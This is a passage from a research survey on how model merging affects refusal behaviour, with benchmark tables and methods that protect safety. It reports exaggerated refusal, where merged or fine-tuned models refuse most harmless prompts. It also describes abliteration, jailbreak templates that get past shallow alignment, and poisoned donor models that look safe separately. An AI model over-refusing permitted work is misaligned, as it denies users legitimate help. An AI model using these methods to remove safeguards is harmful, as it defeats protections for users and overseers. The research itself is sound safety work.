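Merging can also add refusals to a model that has few. In *Merge to Learn*, Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024) built Tülu, a general assistant, from Llama 2 7B. They removed the science examples, a set of programming examples and most of the refusals from its training data to leave room for improvement. They then fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 separately on science, programming and refusals, and added the three resulting task vectors to Tülu.

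They compared this with two ordinary methods. One continues fine-tuning Tülu on the new data, and the other starts again from the pretrained model and trains on the old and new data together. In the table, the safety score averages results on HarmBench, ToxiGen and the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The next column gives the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered.

| Method | Safety | Safe prompts answered | Programming | Science | General skills |
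|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu alone | 50.3 | 99.2 | 37.6 | 27.8 | 49.9 |
| Merging | 84.0 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 26.6 | 51.1 |
| Continued fine-tuning | 99.8 | 16.0 | 58.2 | 37.9 | 40.3 |
| Retraining | 95.0 | 37.2 | 57.9 | 39.2 | 50.1 |

Continued fine-tuning gave an almost perfect safety score, but the model refused nearly everything that looked dangerous, including 84% of the safe prompts. Merging largely avoided this exaggerated refusal, but the merged model refused harmful requests less reliably. It scored 72 out of 100 on HarmBench alone, which means it complied with more than a quarter of the harmful requests.

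The merged model gained nothing in science, although the science vector on its own had raised that score to 34.8. To find out why, Morrison and colleagues merged the skills two at a time. Adding the safety and programming vectors without the science vector cut the science score to 18.8, which suggests that these two vectors interfere with each other. Adding the programming vector also lowered the safety score, from 89.3 with the safety vector alone to 85.0, while adding the science vector left it almost unchanged at 89.1. TIES and DARE, which are supposed to reduce interference, did not help.

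For these merges, Morrison and colleagues set the coefficient to the number of training examples for the new skill divided by the number for general skills, which is only about 0.24 for safety. Adding roughly a quarter of the safety vector was enough to raise the safety score from 50.3 to 89.3. This is almost the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found, where removing a tenth of the instruction tuning did most of the damage. One likely reason is that every example in Morrison and colleagues' safety data was a refusal. Training on such data makes a model much more likely to refuse, as the result for continued fine-tuning shows, so a quarter of the resulting vector can still have a strong effect.

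A strong push towards refusal can also remove subtler safety behaviour. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a one-billion-parameter chat model. They taught one copy to rate medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and it rated 77.0% correctly. They taught the other to refuse harmful requests even when the wording was adversarial, and it refused 88.0% of them. They merged the two copies in equal parts, using four methods.

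The merged models still refused 81–85% of the adversarial prompts, but rated at most 12.9% of the medical prompts correctly. Random guessing among four levels would get about 25% right, so the models had probably stopped rating many of the prompts.

The two task vectors were almost exactly at right angles, so they were not cancelling each other out. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the rating vector in every layer. The researchers had trained the refusal copy on 262,000 examples and the rating copy on about 9,000. TIES favours large changes, and where the two copies had changed a weight in opposite directions, it kept the refusal copy's direction 73.5% of the time.

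As a check, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal copy on only 9,000 examples. If the amount of data explained everything, the merged model should have kept its rating accuracy, but under linear merging accuracy was only 10.5%. DARE combined with TIES partly reversed the pattern, with 20.0% of ratings correct and only 29.2% of adversarial prompts refused. The retrained copy also had a lower refusal rate than the original before merging, at 77.0%, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Merging the original copies with both vectors scaled to the same length would settle the matter, but the researchers left that for later work.

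Their experiment covers only one small model, merged in equal proportions. Still, if the size of the weight changes decides which behaviour survives, a skill that took much more training than the recipient's safety behaviour could overwrite the recipient's refusals. Donor models trained for reasoning are obvious candidates for this.

*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested merging with safety on a larger scale. It took eight Llama and Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and fine-tuned five specialists from each, one each for safety, mathematics, programming, instruction following and multilingual understanding. It then merged each model's five specialists and measured how much of their performance the merged model kept. For Llama-3.2-3B, merges kept 57–81% when the starting model was pretrained and 92–99% when it was instruction-tuned. Some of the performance kept in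 the second case may come from ability the instruction-tuned model had before the specialist fine-tuning.

These percentages are averages over all five skills, so the average would still be 90% if the safety score fell by half and the other four skills were fully preserved.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers calculated the task vector. Hammoud and colleagues subtracted the chat model's weights from the specialist's. If the specialist is a sibling, adding that vector to the chat model averages the two models, so raising λ adds skill and removes safety training at the same time. Ma, Shi and colleagues trained their mathematics adapter on the finished chat model, so their vector contained only the changes from mathematics training, and adding it left the safety training at full strength. This difference alone could explain why a mathematics donor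 looked harmless on Qwen and Llama while the specialists in the earlier experiment did not.

The merged model's refusals also depend on how often the donor itself refuses. Ma, Shi and colleagues merged several supposedly uncensored versions of Qwen2.5-7B into the original at λ = 0.6. The original complied with 20% of harmful requests. Merging in a version that complied with 63% raised that rate to 47%, and merging in one that complied with 68% raised it to 62%. A similarly labelled version complied with only 21% by itself, and merging it into the original did not weaken its refusals. The label is evidently a poor guide to a donor's behaviour, and engineers can learn more by testing the donor directly.

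Merging in an adapter trained on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety. An adapter trained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, raised Qwen's rate from 20% to 28%, and one trained on programming raised it to 24%. Ma, Shi and colleagues tried to predict such losses from the overlap between a donor's task vector and the recipient's safety subspace, but the Alpaca adapter's overlap was small despite the increase it caused.

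Models differ in how much change their refusals can withstand, and a good starting score does not reliably predict which models are robust. Ma, Shi and colleagues merged mathematics into three more chat models at λ = 0.6. The rate stayed at 2% for Gemma-2-9B and rose from 12% to 14% for Phi-4-mini. For Qwen2.5-14B it rose from 8% to 14%, about 24 more requests out of 400, which is more than chance would normally produce. Yet this model started out safer than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, whose rate did not rise.

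The effect of the coefficient varied across these experiments. Llama's harmful response rate with the uncensored donor was 38% at λ = 0.8 and 53% at λ = 1, so most of its refusals survived until the donor nearly replaced it. In Choudhary and colleagues' equal merges, refusal started at 88% and stayed at or above 81%. By contrast, Gemma's ToxiGen score fell sharply once pretrained weights made up a tenth of the mix, and in Zhou and Rodolà's experiment a misaligned behaviour had almost vanished in an equal mix with a harmless adapter. A safety result at one coefficient is therefore weak evidence about the result at another, even for the same pair of models.

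The choice of test can change whether a model counts as well aligned. Hammoud and colleagues found that 91.5% of Mistral's answers to unsafe prompts were safe, and treated it as a well-aligned recipient. Ma, Shi and colleagues found that it complied with 48% of HarmBench requests, and treated it as weakly aligned. Ma, Shi and colleagues used a slightly later version of the model (0.3 instead of 0.2), but the prompts and the judges also differed. The two groups' findings about how well-aligned models respond to merging therefore apply to different kinds of model.

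All these scores come from fixed lists of prompts. Ma, Shi and colleagues found that such scores did not predict how well a merged model resisted adversarial prompting, and that much of the weakness to such prompting was already present in the recipient model before the merge. They also cite research on malicious donors, which shows that an attacker can build components that appear safe separately but produce an unsafe model when merged.

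## Merging a reasoning model with a safety-tuned model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. This training tends to improve several skills at once, so merging such a model with a safety-trained one is closer to a capability jump than adding skill in a single subject.

*ReasonAny* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, with a safety-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reasoning model solved 60% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, while the safety-tuned model solved 13%. It also scored higher on the programming problems in HumanEval (77% against 51%) and the science questions in GPQA (49% against 39%), but lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (53% against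 72%).

It also complied with 46% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, compared with 8% for the safety-tuned model. The researchers merged the two models using six existing methods and one of their own, called ReasonAny. One way to compare the results is to express each merge's score as a share of the gap between its parents:

share of skill gained = (merge − safety-tuned model) / (reasoning model − safety-tuned model)

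The share of safety lost is the same fraction, calculated from harmful response rates. A merge at 0% matches the safety-tuned model, and one at 100% matches the reasoning model. A negative share of skill means the merge scored below the safety-tuned model.

| Model | GSM8K | AIME | Harmful requests complied with | Share of GSM8K gap gained | Share of safety gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuned model | 69.4% | 13.3% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
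| Reasoning model | 87.2% | 60.0% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear averaging | 50.4% | 0% | 31% | −107% | 61% |
| Task arithmetic | 62.2% | 6.7% | 40% | −41% | 84% |
| LED-Merging | 72.5% | 10.0% | 36% | 17% | 74% |
| ReasonAny | 86.3% | 33.3% | 8% | 95% | 0% |
| TIES | 0.8% | 6.7% | 2% | collapsed | collapsed |
| DARE | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | collapsed | collapsed |

Linear averaging and task arithmetic made the model worse at mathematics and less safe. LED-Merging, which tries to keep skill and safety changes on separate weights, gained 17% of the reasoning model's lead in mathematics but lost 74% of the safety-tuned model's lead in safety. ReasonAny gained 95% of the mathematics lead with no measurable loss of safety on HarmBench. Its merged model also scored close to the safety-tuned model on two other safety tests. It scored 1.19 against 1.18 on a harmfulness scale with a maximum of 4, and 4.86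 against 4.90 on SafeChain, which also judges the reasoning text and gives up to 5 points for safe behaviour.

However, the results on GSM8K's school problems overstate how complete the transfer was. On AIME, ReasonAny solved ten of the 30 problems and the reasoning model solved 18, so the merge closed only 43% of the gap between the safety-tuned model and the reasoning model. On MATH, it scored 69.4%, below even the safety-tuned model's 74.0%.

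The researchers did not test for exaggerated refusal. They made the safety-tuned model by further fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data from an earlier project, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, note that the models from that project refused too many benign requests, so ReasonAny's merged model may do the same.

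### Collapse that looks like safety

The TIES and DARE merges complied with fewer harmful requests than the safety-tuned model, but they could barely do other tasks. Given a word problem about a saleswoman's vacuum cleaners, the TIES merge repeatedly wrote that some colours were blue-green colours. HarmBench's classifier only checks whether an answer contains harmful content, so text like this counts as safe.

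A harmful response rate is roughly the share of answers that are coherent multiplied by the share of coherent answers that comply. A merge that wrote coherent text only 5% of the time and complied in 40% of those cases would have a harmful response rate of 2%, the same as the TIES merge's, even though its coherent answers would comply almost as often as the reasoning model's.

Some of these failures show up in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. Yang, Qian and colleagues measured the perplexity of each model's output, which was 9 for the safety-tuned model, 2,420 for TIES and about 506,000 for DARE. But FuseLLM, another existing method, had a perplexity of 44, almost the same as linear averaging, even though it solved only 1.8% of the GSM8K problems. It complied with 1% of the harmful requests. Someone relying on perplexity alone could have mistaken this merge for a safe,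 working model.

Latif and colleagues handle the problem more directly. They report how often the model produced a final answer and calculate the harmful share of those answers, so a missing answer does not count as a refusal. They also judge the reasoning text separately, because a model can give harmful help there and then refuse in its final answer. Garbled answers would still need a separate check, since a judge may record them as answers.

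The collapse probably has more to do with which base models the models were trained from than with safety. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAIN-Merging* that DeepSeek trained this reasoning model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The ReasonAny experiments used the general Qwen2.5-7B as the base for its task vector, so the vector also includes the changes that turned the general model into a mathematical one. WizardCoder had a similar problem when Yu and colleagues calculated its task vector from Llama 2 instead of Code Llama.

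Other researchers have had trouble merging models from the same mathematical branch of the Qwen family. In *FroM* (2025), merging Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with its general and programming counterparts using TIES or DARE produced only garbled text. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* found that about 42% of the weights in the mathematics and programming models had changed in opposite directions. Merging them using DARE, with 90% of the changes deleted, gave a perplexity of about 790,000. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) reports that, in statistical tests, collapse depended on the combination of tasks and the merging method had no significant effect.

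### Does the pattern hold for other models?

Yang, Qian and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and larger Qwen2.5 models, each time using a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the shares calculated from their results. A safety loss above 100% means the merged model was more harmful than either parent.

| Method | Llama 8B: skill gained | Llama 8B: safety lost | Qwen 14B: skill gained | Qwen 14B: safety lost | Qwen 32B: skill gained | Qwen 32B: safety lost |
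|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear averaging | 64% | 7% | −235% | 27% | −6% | 9% |
| Task arithmetic | 21% | 50% | 58% | 20% | −39% | 32% |
| TIES | −28% | 64% | 38% | 333% | 71% | 191% |
| LED-Merging | −4% | 0% | 6% | 193% | −112% | 132% |
| ReasonAny | 73% | 0% | 91% | −20% | 72% | 0% |

The Llama results do not follow the first Qwen pattern. Plain averaging gained 64% of the GSM8K gap and lost 7% of the HarmBench gap, so even a crude merge can sometimes add much skill with little apparent loss of safety. LED-Merging lost no safety on HarmBench but did not improve at mathematics.

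The result also depends on the safety test. On the four-point harmfulness scale, the averaged Llama merge lost 56% of the gap instead of 7%. LED-Merging's Llama merge scored 2.93, far worse than both the safety-tuned model (0.97) and the reasoning model (1.68).

TIES is the clearest example of why the HarmBench scores of collapsed merges can mislead. On HarmBench alone, it would look like one of the safest methods at 7 billion parameters and the most dangerous at 32 billion. At 32 billion the merge worked, closing about as much of the GSM8K gap as ReasonAny did, but the merged model complied with 46% of harmful requests, compared with 26% for the reasoning model and 4% for the safety-tuned one.

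ReasonAny was the only method that added substantial skill in all four pairs without increasing harmful responses on HarmBench. On AIME, which tests difficult reasoning, it closed more of the gap in the larger models: 40% for Llama, 62% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 67% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

Some of the paper's figures must be wrong, however. The safety-tuned Llama model and a biomedical Llama model have identical scores on GSM8K (57.54), MATH (3.00) and the science test ARC-Challenge (35.59). Many merges made with the safety-tuned models also have the same scores, to two decimal places, as the corresponding biomedical merges. Different models are very unlikely to produce so many identical scores, so the researchers may have copied results from one table to another.

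The safety results contain smaller errors. A second table lists ReasonAny's scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on the harmfulness scale and SafeChain as 0.84 and 4.94, which are the Llama merge's scores. A fifth experiment used another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, but its HarmBench column repeats the SafeChain scores. The HarmBench figures for the other four pairs don't repeat them. The shares of skill gained are therefore less reliable than the shares of safety lost, especially for Llama.

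### How ReasonAny chooses weights

ReasonAny starts from the pretrained model and adds a small selection of changes from each parent:

1. Calculate a task vector for the safety-tuned model and another for the reasoning model, both measured from the pretrained model.
2. Run 100 safety examples through the safety-tuned model and 100 reasoning examples through the reasoning model. Score each weight by the average size of its gradient (how steeply the error changes with it).
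3. Select the 5% of weights with the highest scores on the safety examples and the 5% with the lowest scores on the reasoning examples.
4. Remove every weight that appears in both selections, so that it receives neither change.
5. Add the remaining selected changes to the pretrained model.

In symbols,

θ_merged = θ_pretrained + λ_s(τ_safety ⊙ M_s) + λ_r(τ_reasoning ⊙ M_r)

where M_s and M_r contain a 1 for each selected weight and a 0 for every other weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists weight by weight. At least 90% of the merged model's weights keep their pretrained values.

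Choosing the lowest gradients for reasoning is unusual, since most methods treat a high gradient as a sign that a weight matters. Yang, Qian and colleagues tested this by adding only parts of the reasoning vector to the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the 10% of changes with the lowest gradients gave a GSM8K score of 83%, whereas adding the changes with the highest gradients made the model collapse. They conclude that reasoning ability is encoded mainly in low-gradient weights.

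Changes to weights with low gradients are, almost by definition, the least likely to break a model. The experiment may therefore show which changes can safely be added on their own more than it shows where reasoning is stored.

A method from the same first author gives some reason for doubt. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RCP-Merging*, protect the weights with *high* gradients on reasoning examples. They keep the entire reasoning vector and filter the changes from a second model, using a penalty for each weight that comes to

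penalty = ½ × (average squared gradient) × (second model's weight − reasoning model's weight)²

RCP-Merging is more likely to keep a weight change if it helps the second model's speciality and does little damage to reasoning. The two methods make opposite assumptions about which weights reasoning needs. When the second model was biomedical, RCP-Merging scored 9.5% higher on average than the best earlier method. The experiments covered medicine and finance and did not measure safety. If the second model were safety-tuned, the filter could discard safety changes that interfered with reasoning.

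In ReasonAny, selecting safety weights reduced the merged 7-billion-parameter model's compliance with harmful requests from 18% to 8%. When the researchers skipped the selection of reasoning weights, the model solved only 0.15% of the GSM8K problems.

The comparison with the older methods was somewhat uneven, because ReasonAny added its selected changes at full strength (λ = 1), while task arithmetic, TIES and DARE used λ = 0.3. For task arithmetic in its usual form, this setting cuts the safety training to 30% of its original strength, which could account for much of the loss of refusals. ReasonAny's scores improved as λ rose from 0.1 to 1, so some of its advantage may come from the higher λ.

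ReasonAny also uses safety examples to select what to keep. Its results show that a merge can combine much of a reasoning model's skill with low harmful response rates if someone deliberately protects the safety changes. They are much weaker evidence that safety training would survive a gain in reasoning without that protection.

### Adding only the reasoning

A donor's task vector contains everything its training changed, including its style of answering and perhaps its willingness to comply. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to isolate the reasoning. They took two public Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on the same GSM8K training problems. One had learned from worked solutions, and the other had gone through further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded good reasoning. The researchers subtracted the first model from the second and added the difference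 to an ordinary chat model:

θ_enhanced = θ_chat + α(θ_reinforcement − θ_solutions)

Whatever the two donors have in common cancels out.

With α = 1, adding the vector raised the 7-billion-parameter chat model's GSM8K score from 55.3% to 58.9% and its HumanEval score from 76.8% to 79.3%, but lowered its score on SciQ, a science test, from 39.6% to 38.1%. Adding the instruction "Think step by step" to the prompts brought the GSM8K score up to 60.3%, but the original chat model was tested without that instruction, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to the vector. Subtracting the vector from a smaller chat model cut its GSM8K score from about 45% to 33%, which supports the view that the vector affects reasoning. Each result comes from a single run.

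These gains are small compared with the difference between the DeepSeek reasoning models and ordinary chat models, but they extended to programming even though the donors were trained only on word problems. In principle, this approach should affect refusals less than averaging does, because it does not dilute the safety training. None of the five tests that Zbeeb and colleagues ran measures safety, although Hammoud had led the 2024 study of how merging affects refusals.

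Huang and colleagues instead started from a reasoning model and added the task vector of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because reasoning models often ignore instructions about the form of an answer. The main directions of the two models' task vectors were nearly at right angles, with an average similarity below 0.1 in almost every part of the network (0 means at right angles and 1 means identical).

This suggested that the skills would combine without interference, but task arithmetic still damaged the output. The reasoning model normally writes a marker between its reasoning and its answer, and after the merge that marker was missing from 6.4% of outputs.

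Suppose, for example, that a unit outputs the weighted sum of two inputs. Reasoning training raises only the first weight, by 1, and instruction training raises only the second, also by 1. The two changes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles, but if both inputs equal 1, adding the instruction change still raises the output by 1. With these inputs, a change leaves the output unchanged only if its two components sum to zero, and the nearest such change to (0, 1) is (−0.5, 0.5).

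RAIN-Merging makes this kind of correction throughout the network. It records the inputs each part receives at the reasoning markers in 150 examples, then removes the portion of the instruction vector that would change the outputs there. A second step strengthens the changes in parts of the network that attend closely to the user's instructions.

After this treatment, every output had the marker. The reasoning model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 55.5% to 63.2%, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 64.8% to 68.8%. Task arithmetic had raised the IFEval score to 60.4% and slightly lowered the mathematics average.

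TIES did not collapse in these experiments and scored 65.4% on the mathematics tests, although the two models were closely related to the pair that had failed in ReasonAny. Starting from a finished reasoning model may explain the difference, because the merge then only has to add the comparatively small changes from instruction tuning.

The missing markers are a reason to doubt that a merge will preserve refusals just because the task vectors are orthogonal. Similarly, Choudhary and colleagues merged two nearly orthogonal vectors, and the model lost its ability to rate medical prompts. Huang and colleagues warn that merging can cause "safety drift", including new weaknesses to adversarial prompts, but the tests they list cover instructions, reasoning, programming, writing and simulated tasks, not safety. Of these four attempts to merge reasoning with another model, only ReasonAny includes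 safety measurements.

Those measurements don't explain why a merged model complies more often. The merge may have weakened its safety training, or reasoning at length may itself make refusal less likely. Latif and colleagues found evidence for the second effect in Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing any weights. Turning it on raised the share of harmful final answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 16.4% to 18.9% in the 4-billion-parameter model. The rise in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 18.3% to 20.0%, was small enough to be due to chance. Testing a merged model with and without its reasoning could separate the two causes.

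## Where safety sits in the weights, and merging methods that protect it

ReasonAny preserved refusals by choosing which weight changes to combine. This can only work if refusal depends on some changes more than others. Several groups have looked for those changes by comparing two versions of the same model, one that refuses harmful requests and one that doesn't.

### The safety subspace

Ma, Shi and colleagues compared three chat models with "abliterated" versions of them, whose makers had removed the refusals and changed as little else as possible. Each layer's weights form matrices (grids of numbers), so the difference between two versions of a layer is also a matrix. Singular value decomposition splits it into a ranked sum of simple patterns:

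W_chat − W_abliterated = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in the layer's output, and its σ gives the strength of the pattern, with the strongest first. A layer's safety subspace consists of all combinations of its first k directions, where k is small, such as 1 or 8.

A donor's task vector τ usually lies partly inside this subspace and partly outside it. Its overlap is the share of its squared length that lies inside:

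overlap = ‖Pτ‖² / ‖τ‖²

where Pτ is the inside part. Suppose a layer has two output dimensions and its safety direction is (1, 0). A donor change of (−0.3, 0.4) has a squared length of 0.25, and 0.09 of that lies along the safety direction, so the overlap is 36%. Deleting the inside part leaves (0, 0.4). If refusal depends only on the safety subspace, the remaining change can't affect it.

To check that the subspace was related to refusal, the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B with the leading direction removed from its weights. Its harmful response rate rose from 20% to 64%, while its GSM8K score fell from 80% to 79% and its MMLU score from 74% to 73%. The direction therefore had a large effect on refusal and very little on arithmetic or general knowledge. The check is partly circular, though, because the maker of the abliterated model had removed a refusal direction, and the comparison finds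 that direction again.

Adapters for mathematics, programming, medicine, finance and law each overlapped with the refusal-removal subspace by about 0.1%, while the uncensored donors overlapped with it by about 99%. The high figure is almost guaranteed, because the subspace was defined using the same kind of refusal removal. The low figures are less informative than they look, because a random change would also have almost no overlap when the subspace covers only a few of several thousand directions.

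### Damage from outside the subspace

Two donors weakened refusals despite having a low overlap, which should have left refusals intact. The Alpaca adapter weakened Qwen's refusals with an overlap of only 3.4%. The more serious exception was one of the uncensored versions of Qwen, which more than doubled the recipient's harmful response rate. It had lost its own refusals through further fine-tuning instead of abliteration, and its overlap was about 0.1%, as low as that of the mathematics adapter.

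A model can evidently lose its refusals in more than one way, and the subspace captures only one of them. Among six public abliterated models, the overlap barely predicted how many harmful requests each one answered. Ma, Shi and colleagues also tried to predict from these measurements how much a merge would weaken a model against adversarial prompts, and did no better than chance. (They had only three recipients and two skills to work with.)

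### Does safety have directions of its own?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, doubt that any set of directions affects only safety. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they took the leading directions of the weight difference between the aligned chat model and its pretrained version. They then fine-tuned the chat model on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and measured how much of each weight change lay along those directions.

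The share of the weight change that lay along those directions was about the same for harmful training as for mathematics training, and no larger than the share along randomly chosen directions. If the directions were specific to safety, the share should have been larger for harmful training. Changes along the alignment directions did affect behaviour more than equally large changes along random ones, but they did so in both kinds of training, improving mathematics more in one and making the model more harmful in the other. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions in which any training has large effects.

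They also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, this raised the GSM8K score from 61% to 73% and the harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale of 1 to 5. Across the models, filtering out the changes along the alignment directions lowered both scores together. It lowered mathematical accuracy more than filtering out random directions did, without reducing harmfulness any faster.

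The researchers also compared the main directions of the different updates. The largest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics training, although harmful training might be expected to share more directions with alignment, which it undoes. When they repeated the comparison with models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers, the largest overlap was between safety training and mathematics training.

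These findings are consistent with the Qwen measurement because they come from different pairs of models. A pretrained model learns to answer questions and follow instructions as well as to refuse when it is turned into a chat model, so the main directions of that change reflect all three. A chat model and its abliterated version differ mostly in refusal. Several protective methods build their subspace from a pretrained model and a chat model, and the objection applies most strongly to these.

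### Which parts of the network carry refusal

Refusal could also be concentrated in particular layers. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic*, tested this in a merge of two 32-billion-parameter models, one specialised in reasoning and the other in safety. They reset selected layers of the merged model to their values in the starting model and repeated three safety tests. Most of the resets lowered the scores, some much more than others, and a few raised them slightly. The merged model's safety therefore depended on many layers.

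This is compatible with the one-direction result, because the safety subspace has its own direction in every layer. Refusal could occupy a narrow part of each layer and still be spread through the whole network.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) worked in the opposite direction in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copying weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model that complied with harmful requests. They distinguished attention weights, which move information between tokens, from MLP weights, which process it at each token separately. The table shows how many of 30 harmful requests the altered model refused. The researchers chose requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered.

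| Weights copied | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Llama-3.1-8B: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |

The MLP weights carried much more of the refusal behaviour than the attention weights in both models. They also carried exaggerated refusal. The altered DeepSeek model refused 11 of 30 harmless requests with the MLP weights and none with the attention weights.

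The researchers then copied the MLP weights four layers at a time, always adding the group that produced the most new refusals. In all six searches, they added layers 8 to 11 first. In five of the six, adding another group at some point reduced refusals. Refusal therefore can't be a sum of contributions from each layer, and a merge that keeps half of the safety changes could keep far more or far less than half of the refusals. With 30 requests per test, small differences between groups could be due to chance.

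*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) offers an explanation for this dependence between parts, describing refusal as a circuit with several stages. Some attention heads (small units within the attention layers) respond to harmful requests, a set of neurons carries that signal forward, and other attention heads turn it into a refusal. Suppressing the detecting heads disrupted the later stages of refusal. Strengthening parts of the circuit in six models improved safety under adversarial attack by 26.5% but reduced accuracy on four ordinary tests by 1.7%. If refusal works this way, copying a later stage without the earlier ones might achieve nothing, and damage at any stage could stop a refusal.

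### The first few words of an answer

Other researchers study when refusal happens in an answer, rather than where it sits in the weights. Ma, Shi and colleagues cite work by Qi, Panda and others showing that aligned models encode refusal mainly in the first few tokens of the answer, which researchers call shallow alignment. A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with an apology will usually continue as a refusal. If the answer opens differently, the model may have had little training in switching to a refusal.

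*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on the first tokens of answers to harmful requests changes a model's internal activity partly along the same few directions that carry refusal. Training on refusals with more varied openings can spread refusal over more directions, which makes it harder to disable by removing one direction. The safety subspace may therefore be narrow partly because the refusals in the training data are so alike.

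Shallow alignment also makes a fixed list of plain requests less informative, because a plain request mainly tests whether the model opens with a refusal. Ma, Shi and colleagues repeated their tests with public jailbreak templates, which wrap a request in wording designed to get past that opening. Qwen and Llama merges with mathematics had looked safe on plain requests, but with the templates the Qwen merges complied with 66–76% of requests and the Llama merges with 22–24%. Gemma-2-9B merged with mathematics went from 2%, the lowest rate on plain requests among the six models tested, to 60%. Gemma without the merge complied with 64% of the templated requests, so the weakness was there before the merge.

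### Removing the harmful part of a donor

SubSafe-Merge, which Ma, Shi and colleagues propose, applies the geometric account directly. It deletes the part of the donor's task vector that lies inside the safety subspace and adds the rest:

θ_merged = θ_recipient + λ(τ − Pτ)

With the uncensored donors at λ = 0.6, the ordinary merge had a harmful response rate of 46% for Qwen and 31% for Llama. SubSafe-Merge lowered both rates to 18%, close to those of the original chat models, and Qwen's GSM8K score stayed at 80%.

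This is a weak test of the method. With an overlap of 99.3%, deleting the part of the donor vector inside the subspace leaves only about 8% of the vector's length (the square root of 0.007), so the result is almost the original chat model. The donor also had no new skill to preserve. A more useful test would use a donor with both a new skill and damage inside the subspace. The method made little difference for the two exceptions described earlier, whose damage lay outside the subspace. It changed the rate from 28% to 29% for the Alpaca adapter and from 47% to 45% for the fine-tuned uncensored model.

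SubSafe-Merge also can't make a model safer than its recipient. It brought Mistral's rate of compliance with plain harmful requests back to its pre-merge level of 48%. Under an automated search for adversarial wording, the merged Mistral complied with 66% of requests, compared with 50% for the original.

### Partly undoing the fine-tuning

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, use a simpler repair that needs no safety data. They fine-tune a chat model on a new task, then average its weights with those of the original chat model. This is the merge with a descendant donor described earlier.

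Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 1.2% of the requests in HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Fine-tuning on conversations between patients and doctors raised that to 38.9%, and merging then reduced it to 4.1%. The score on the medical task rose from 0.52 to 0.57 with fine-tuning and stayed at 0.57 after the merge. The score measures only how closely the model's answers resemble reference answers, so it may miss differences in medical accuracy.

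The researchers chose λ by task score alone, and values of about 0.5 to 0.6 worked best. Removing roughly half of the fine-tuning eliminated more than 90% of the added harmful responses without reducing the measured skill. The misaligned behaviour in Zhou and Rodolà's adapters also faded disproportionately.

Other merging methods did less well on the medical task, with harmful response rates of 24.3% for SLERP and 23.4% for DARE. SLERP and plain averaging should produce nearly identical weights for two models this similar, so the gap between them probably reflects how the experiment chose or applied the coefficients more than any advantage of linear over spherical interpolation.

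### Adding a safety vector back

RESTA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria introduced in 2024, treats safety as a skill with its own task vector. It takes the difference between a safe model and an unsafe version of it, and adds that difference to the fine-tuned model:

θ_repaired = θ_tuned + λ(θ_safe − θ_unsafe)

Unlike averaging, this leaves the new skill at full strength, although the safety vector can still interfere with it. The vector can also make a model refuse too often. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, applied a version of RESTA to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already refused readily. Its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from under 10% to over 40% on both tests. The model also became easier to jailbreak. On requests it hadn't seen in training, the jailbreak success rate rose from 21% to 35.5%.

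Zhao and colleagues' own method, SafePatching, adds two vectors instead of one. One reduces harmful answers and the other reduces exaggerated refusal, and the method places each vector's most important changes on different weights. SafePatching lowered the success rate of the same jailbreaks to 7.5%, and the model refused fewer than 4% of the harmless requests. Average scores on general tests barely changed.

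Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, refine RESTA's approach in two ways. They derive the safety vector Δ from a linear approximation of the model, which is meant to keep it from affecting other skills. They also scale the vector separately for each downstream model and each layer i:

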